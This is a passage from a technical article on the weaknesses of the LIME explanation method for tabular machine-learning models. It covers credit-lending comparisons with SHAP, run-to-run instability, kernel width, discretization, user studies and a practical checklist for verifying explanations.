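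| | SHAP, ranked by harm to the applicant | LIME | Four random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar applicants whom the model would accept (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Change in predicted default probability | −4 points | +1 point | 0 points |
| Refused applicants accepted after the change | 13% | 3% | 2% |

On complex models, LIME did little better than picking features at random, and the predicted risk rose slightly on average after the changes. It performed well on simple models, as in the 2016 paper, but lenders need it least for those.

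The choice of method explains only part of the gap. Two of the three LIME entries ranked features by the absolute size of their weights, so they could wrongly give a feature that had counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusal. The two SHAP entries that ranked features this way also did worse, with about 19% of similar applicants accepted. But even LIME's best result was 20%, so a better ranking alone would probably not have closed the gap. A lender that uses either method should at least discard features that helped the applicant.

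The test did not cover the last step, in which lenders turn features into the reasons that applicants read, and its models had not gone through the checks a lender would run before using them. It is also weak evidence of how many lenders use LIME. Still, four of the five companies had chosen SHAP, and *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes another Shapley-based method for the same task.

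SHAP also suits the legal question better. The American guidance lets lenders find the principal reasons by comparing a refused applicant with a benchmark, such as the average applicant or those who only just passed. Shapley values can divide the whole gap between the applicant's score and the benchmark's among the features. Lime's weights for tabular data don't necessarily add up to that gap, because by default they are based on comparing ranges of values rather than comparing the applicant with a benchmark.

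SHAP has its own problems with credit data, where many columns carry nearly the same information. Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020) tested SHAP, but not LIME, on artificial data in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, a paper from the bank Capital One and New York University. Adding redundant columns substantially changed SHAP's values for the original features, even though the rule that generated the outcomes stayed the same.

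## When do lime's explanations mislead people?

Lime's weights can misrepresent the model, and people can misread weights that are correct. Most of the technical problems come from how lime generates its perturbed samples. It draws them at random, spreads them widely, fills in each table column separately and reduces numbers to ranges.

### Repeated runs

Two runs of lime on the same input and model usually give slightly different weights, because each run draws new samples. Every explainer accepts a seed, `random_state`, to fix the random draws, but lime doesn't set one by default. Even with a seed, a second call to the same explainer continues the random sequence and gives new weights. To reproduce the first weights, the user has to create the explainer again with the same seed.

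For tabular data, the noise is easy to estimate. With 5,000 samples, a column's weight is roughly the difference between the average prediction for about 1,250 samples that match the row and the average for the 3,750 that don't. If the surrogate typically misses the model's prediction by 0.2, the standard error of the weight is about $0.2\sqrt{1/1250 + 1/3750}$, or 0.0065. This hardly matters for a weight of 0.8, but it would put two columns with true weights of 0.02 and 0.03 in the wrong order about one time in seven. Using four times as many samples would halve the standard error.

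The 2016 paper's claim that LIME is fairly robust to sampling noise is therefore often true of the largest weights and false of the small ones. Visani and colleagues point out that many users never notice the problem, because they run LIME once and accept the result. Their first stability index, the Variables Stability Index (VSI), measures whether repeated runs select the same features:

$$\text{VSI} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{a<b} \frac{|F_a \cap F_b|}{p}$$

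Here $m$ is the number of runs, $F_a$ is the set of features in run $a$, and $p$ is the number of features in each explanation. Suppose two of three runs select age, income and debt, and the third selects age, income and occupation. The three pairs of runs share 3, 2 and 2 features out of 3, so the VSI is 78%. If the user asks for ten features from a ten-column table, the VSI is always 100% and therefore uninformative.

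The second index, the Coefficients Stability Index, measures how often the confidence intervals for the same feature's weight overlap between runs. A high score doesn't mean that the weights are precise, because noisier weights have wider intervals, which overlap more easily.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how much explanations from lime 0.2.0.1 vary between runs. The model was a random forest that used 1994 American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel explained 120 predictions five times each with lime and three times each with Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that also treats the model as a black box. The median correlation between two runs' rankings of the 12 features was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for Kernel SHAP. The top three features were typically the same in every run.

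Age's share of the total weight varied about five times as much between LIME runs as between SHAP runs. But Kernel SHAP ran the model on up to 60,000 inputs per explanation, while LIME used 5,000. Noise falls with the square root of the number of samples, so using twelve times as many samples would have cut LIME's noise by a factor of about 3.5 and closed most of the gap.

### The kernel width

Stable weights can still describe the wrong area around the input. ELI5's documentation page *LIME* warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations. Kopper demonstrates this in *LIME and Neighborhood* with simulated data and LIME in R. The model's predictions rise and fall in a wave as one feature increases. At the chosen point, the curve has a slope of about −4.5, which LIME finds with a kernel width of 0.08. With a width of 2, LIME's estimate averages 0.64 because the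 surrogate fits one line through the whole wave.

In another of Kopper's tests, a feature had a slope of 5 below a threshold and no effect above it. Kernel widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the right slope. Wider kernels gave slopes closer to the average of 2.5, while narrower ones gave weights that varied wildly over 100 runs. For a model that was linear everywhere, any width worked if it wasn't too small.

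Kopper suggests using the smallest width that still gives stable weights. *OptiLIME* (2020) instead looks for the most stable explanation whose surrogate fits well enough, as measured by $R^2$.

With discretization on, users can't narrow the kernel much for a table. If the table has ten columns, only about two of 5,000 samples match the row being explained in eight or more columns, so a very narrow kernel would fit the surrogate to a handful of samples. The default kernel avoids this only because it is wide enough to cover nearly the whole training range.

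Such a wide neighbourhood causes errors when a model treats groups differently. Suppose a lender's model uses savings to judge homeowners and rent to judge tenants, and half of the people in the training data are tenants. Rent has no effect on a homeowner's prediction. But about half of lime's samples turn the homeowner into a tenant, so lime gives rent about half the weight it would deserve for a tenant. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows that LIME and Shapley values both make this kind of mistake, even when the features are independent and there is no sampling noise.

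More variables make it harder to keep an explanation local. When Visani and colleagues applied LIME to a credit model with 100 variables, it gave almost all of them similar, small weights. With so many variables, the samples all lie at nearly the same distance from the input, so the kernel can't give the closest ones more influence. The team advises reducing the number of variables before training the model.

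### Samples that could not exist

Because lime draws each column separately, it runs the model on rare or impossible cases. Patel's example is a 17-year-old with a doctorate. If a table lists both monthly and annual income, lime puts the two in the same quartile only a quarter of the time, so at least three quarters of its samples have contradictory incomes. The model wasn't trained on such rows and its predictions for them may be arbitrary, but lime still fits the surrogate to them. Someone can also exploit the difference between these samples and real data to build a biased model whose LIME and SHAP explanations look harmless.

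Users can remove some of the worst cases by dropping redundant columns, as Patel did with one that repeated each person's education level as a number. Declaring categorical columns also helps, because lime always gives a declared column exactly one value. If occupation is instead spread over several yes/no columns, a sample can have two occupations or none.

Other tools sample differently. ELI5 can generate samples that resemble the original dataset. DLIME, a variant of LIME, uses rows from the training data instead of random samples, so its explanations don't change between runs. Visani and colleagues warn that DLIME may approximate the model badly where training rows are scarce.

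Ribeiro's roadmap for lime lists better sampling for tables as unfinished work and suggests conditional sampling, which would account for relations between columns. It also lists alternatives to discretization. Users can now turn discretization off, but lime still samples each column independently.

### Discretization

Discretization can make a weight's sign misleading even when the model is a straight line. Suppose a model's output rises by 1 for every standard deviation of a feature, and the feature follows a bell curve. Lime compares the row's quartile with the other three, which gives these weights:

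| Quartile of the row's value | Average output in that quartile | Average output elsewhere | Lime's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.27 | 0.42 | −1.69 |
| Second | −0.32 | 0.11 | −0.43 |
| Third | 0.32 | −0.11 | 0.43 |
| Highest | 1.27 | −0.42 | 1.69 |

Raising the feature's value always raises the output, but the weight is negative for half of the rows, so the user can't tell from its sign which way to change the value. With three equal ranges instead of four, a row in the middle range would get a weight of zero, however steep the slope. According to Amoukou and Brunel's summary, Garreau and von Luxburg found more generally that an important variable's weight can vanish when the user changes one of LIME's parameters.

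In a related study, Patel tested how an explanation changes if someone groups ages into ranges before the model receives them. The random forest stayed the same, but it received the midpoint of each person's age range. Patel tried three, five and ten ranges, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people, and compared the change in age's weight in the explanation with the change between ordinary repeated runs.

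Kernel SHAP's weight for age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its own noise across the six cases. LIME's weight changed by more than its noise in only two cases, both with three ranges, where the change was 3.2 and 1.15 times the noise. The grouping also changed LIME's feature rankings less than rerunning LIME did, partly because Patel used the same random samples before and after the grouping but different ones to measure the noise.

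The result is only weak evidence that discretization changes LIME's explanations. Patel turned off lime's own discretization to avoid grouping ages twice, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the package's default. It also covers only one feature, one dataset and one type of model. LIME's small response is not necessarily a strength, since a straight line fitted across several age ranges may smooth out real steps in the model's behaviour.

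### A benchmark with mixed results

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) found that LIME did badly on one measure and well on another. Their paper, *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, used 32 datasets and three types of model to compare LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average.

The first measure, scored from −1 to 1, tested whether changing a feature moved the prediction as much as the explanation implied. LIME's scores varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.33. Its average was below Kernel SHAP's in 19 of the 20 groups of results.

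The second measured how much an explanation changed after small changes to the input. LIME's group averages ranged from 0.12 to 0.45, while Kernel SHAP's ranged from 0.89 to 1.46 (lower is more stable). This suggests that LIME isn't always the less stable method. It doesn't show that LIME's explanations are more accurate, because an explainer that gave the same answer for every input would get a perfect score.

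The team used the LIME implementation in Captum, another Python library, with 200 samples and a kernel width of 0.1. The lime package defaults to 5,000 samples and a much wider kernel, so its scores could be quite different. The team also used only 200 samples for Kernel SHAP, which may explain part of its sensitivity.

### How people misread explanations

Even a correct weight only describes how the model behaves. If a model gives married people a higher probability of a high income, "married" may get a positive weight, but this doesn't mean that getting married would raise anyone's pay. A convincing chart for one prediction is also little evidence about the model's other predictions.

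In two studies, researchers watched data scientists use charts of this kind, but both studies tested SHAP, not lime. The first, *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), involved 11 people at a large technology company. Some used SHAP, and the others used a generalized additive model, which is simple enough to plot directly. The participants worked with an income model and could find six problems, most of which the researchers had planted in the data. On average they found 2.5, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

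To create one of the problems, the team changed the recorded age of 10% of high earners to 38, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One participant who saw it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable than those who saw the correct charts, but about as willing to deploy it. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the scores in the charts for single predictions meant.

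In the second study, *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave 12 experts and 11 novices a model that predicted who survived the Titanic. Novices tended to treat SHAP's output as the truth and build stories around it. Experts used it mainly to check their own ideas, often ignored it, and in several cases blamed SHAP for problems in the data or the model. The novices scored slightly higher on questions about the model, 81% against 74%, though the groups were too small for this difference to mean much.

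Lime's bar charts also show numbers whose meaning isn't obvious, so its users probably make similar mistakes. Neither study can show how often this happens, or whether lime's charts are easier to read than SHAP's.

### When LIME and SHAP disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. According to Patel's summary, practitioners settle these conflicts with ad hoc rules of thumb. A team that always trusts its usual tool may never find out why the methods disagree.

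Sometimes lime and SHAP disagree but are both right. In the straight-line model from the table above, two people who are 0.1 and 0.6 standard deviations above the average are both in the third quartile, so lime gives the feature a weight of 0.43 for each of them. SHAP gives 0.1 and 0.6, because it compares each person's value with the average instead of comparing ranges. The choice of method should depend on which comparison matters to the user.

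An explanation can also be wrong when the two agree, because both can give weight to a feature that has no effect on the prediction, such as rent in the homeowner's case.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's later method, Anchors, replaces weights with a rule. For an income model, the rule might be "never married and under 30". If the rule is a good anchor, the model nearly always makes the same prediction for people who fit it, whatever their other features are. The rule shows which other people the explanation covers, which a list of weights doesn't. But it doesn't show how much each feature matters, and Anchors also tests its rules on perturbed samples, so unrealistic samples can produce misleading rules too.

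*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists 14 variants of LIME, including Anchors and the paper's own method. Many are meant to make explanations more stable or more faithful. The lime package includes none of them, so its users have to install other software or check lime's output themselves.

### How to check an explanation

For a table, the first check takes a few lines of code:

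```python
for seed in range(10):
    explainer = LimeTabularExplainer(train, random_state=seed)
    exp = explainer.explain_instance(row, model.predict_proba,
                                     num_samples=20000)
    print(exp.score, exp.as_list())
```

1. **Vary the seed.** A feature whose weight changes sign between runs should not appear in a conclusion. Once the results are consistent, the user can fix one seed so that others can reproduce the explanation. Fixing a seed without trying others only hides the noise.

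2. **Raise the number of samples.** The code above uses 20,000 instead of 5,000, which should halve the noise. More samples can't correct a bad kernel width or unrealistic combinations of values.

3. **Vary the width and the discretization.** Half and double the default width are reasonable values to try, with more samples for the narrower kernel. Setting `discretize_continuous=False` makes lime estimate slopes instead of comparing ranges. If the main features change, the explanation depends on the settings, and the user should report them with it.

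4. **Read $R^2$, which the code prints first.** A low value is a warning, though discretization alone can cause one. In the straight-line example, $R^2$ would be about 0.54 for a row in the lowest quartile and 0.04 for one in the second, because on/off features can't describe changes within a range. A high value isn't proof of a good explanation, since a very narrow kernel can produce one by fitting almost nothing but the input itself. In Patel's experiment, the median $R^2$ stayed at about 0.54 even when age's weight changed by more than the noise.

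5. **Test the claim on the model.** If the explanation implies that a person's low age reduced the prediction, the user can give the same person several higher ages, keep the other values plausible and run the model again. Doing this for several real people also shows whether the claim holds beyond one case. If the predictions don't move as the explanation implies, the user should reject the explanation, however stable it is.
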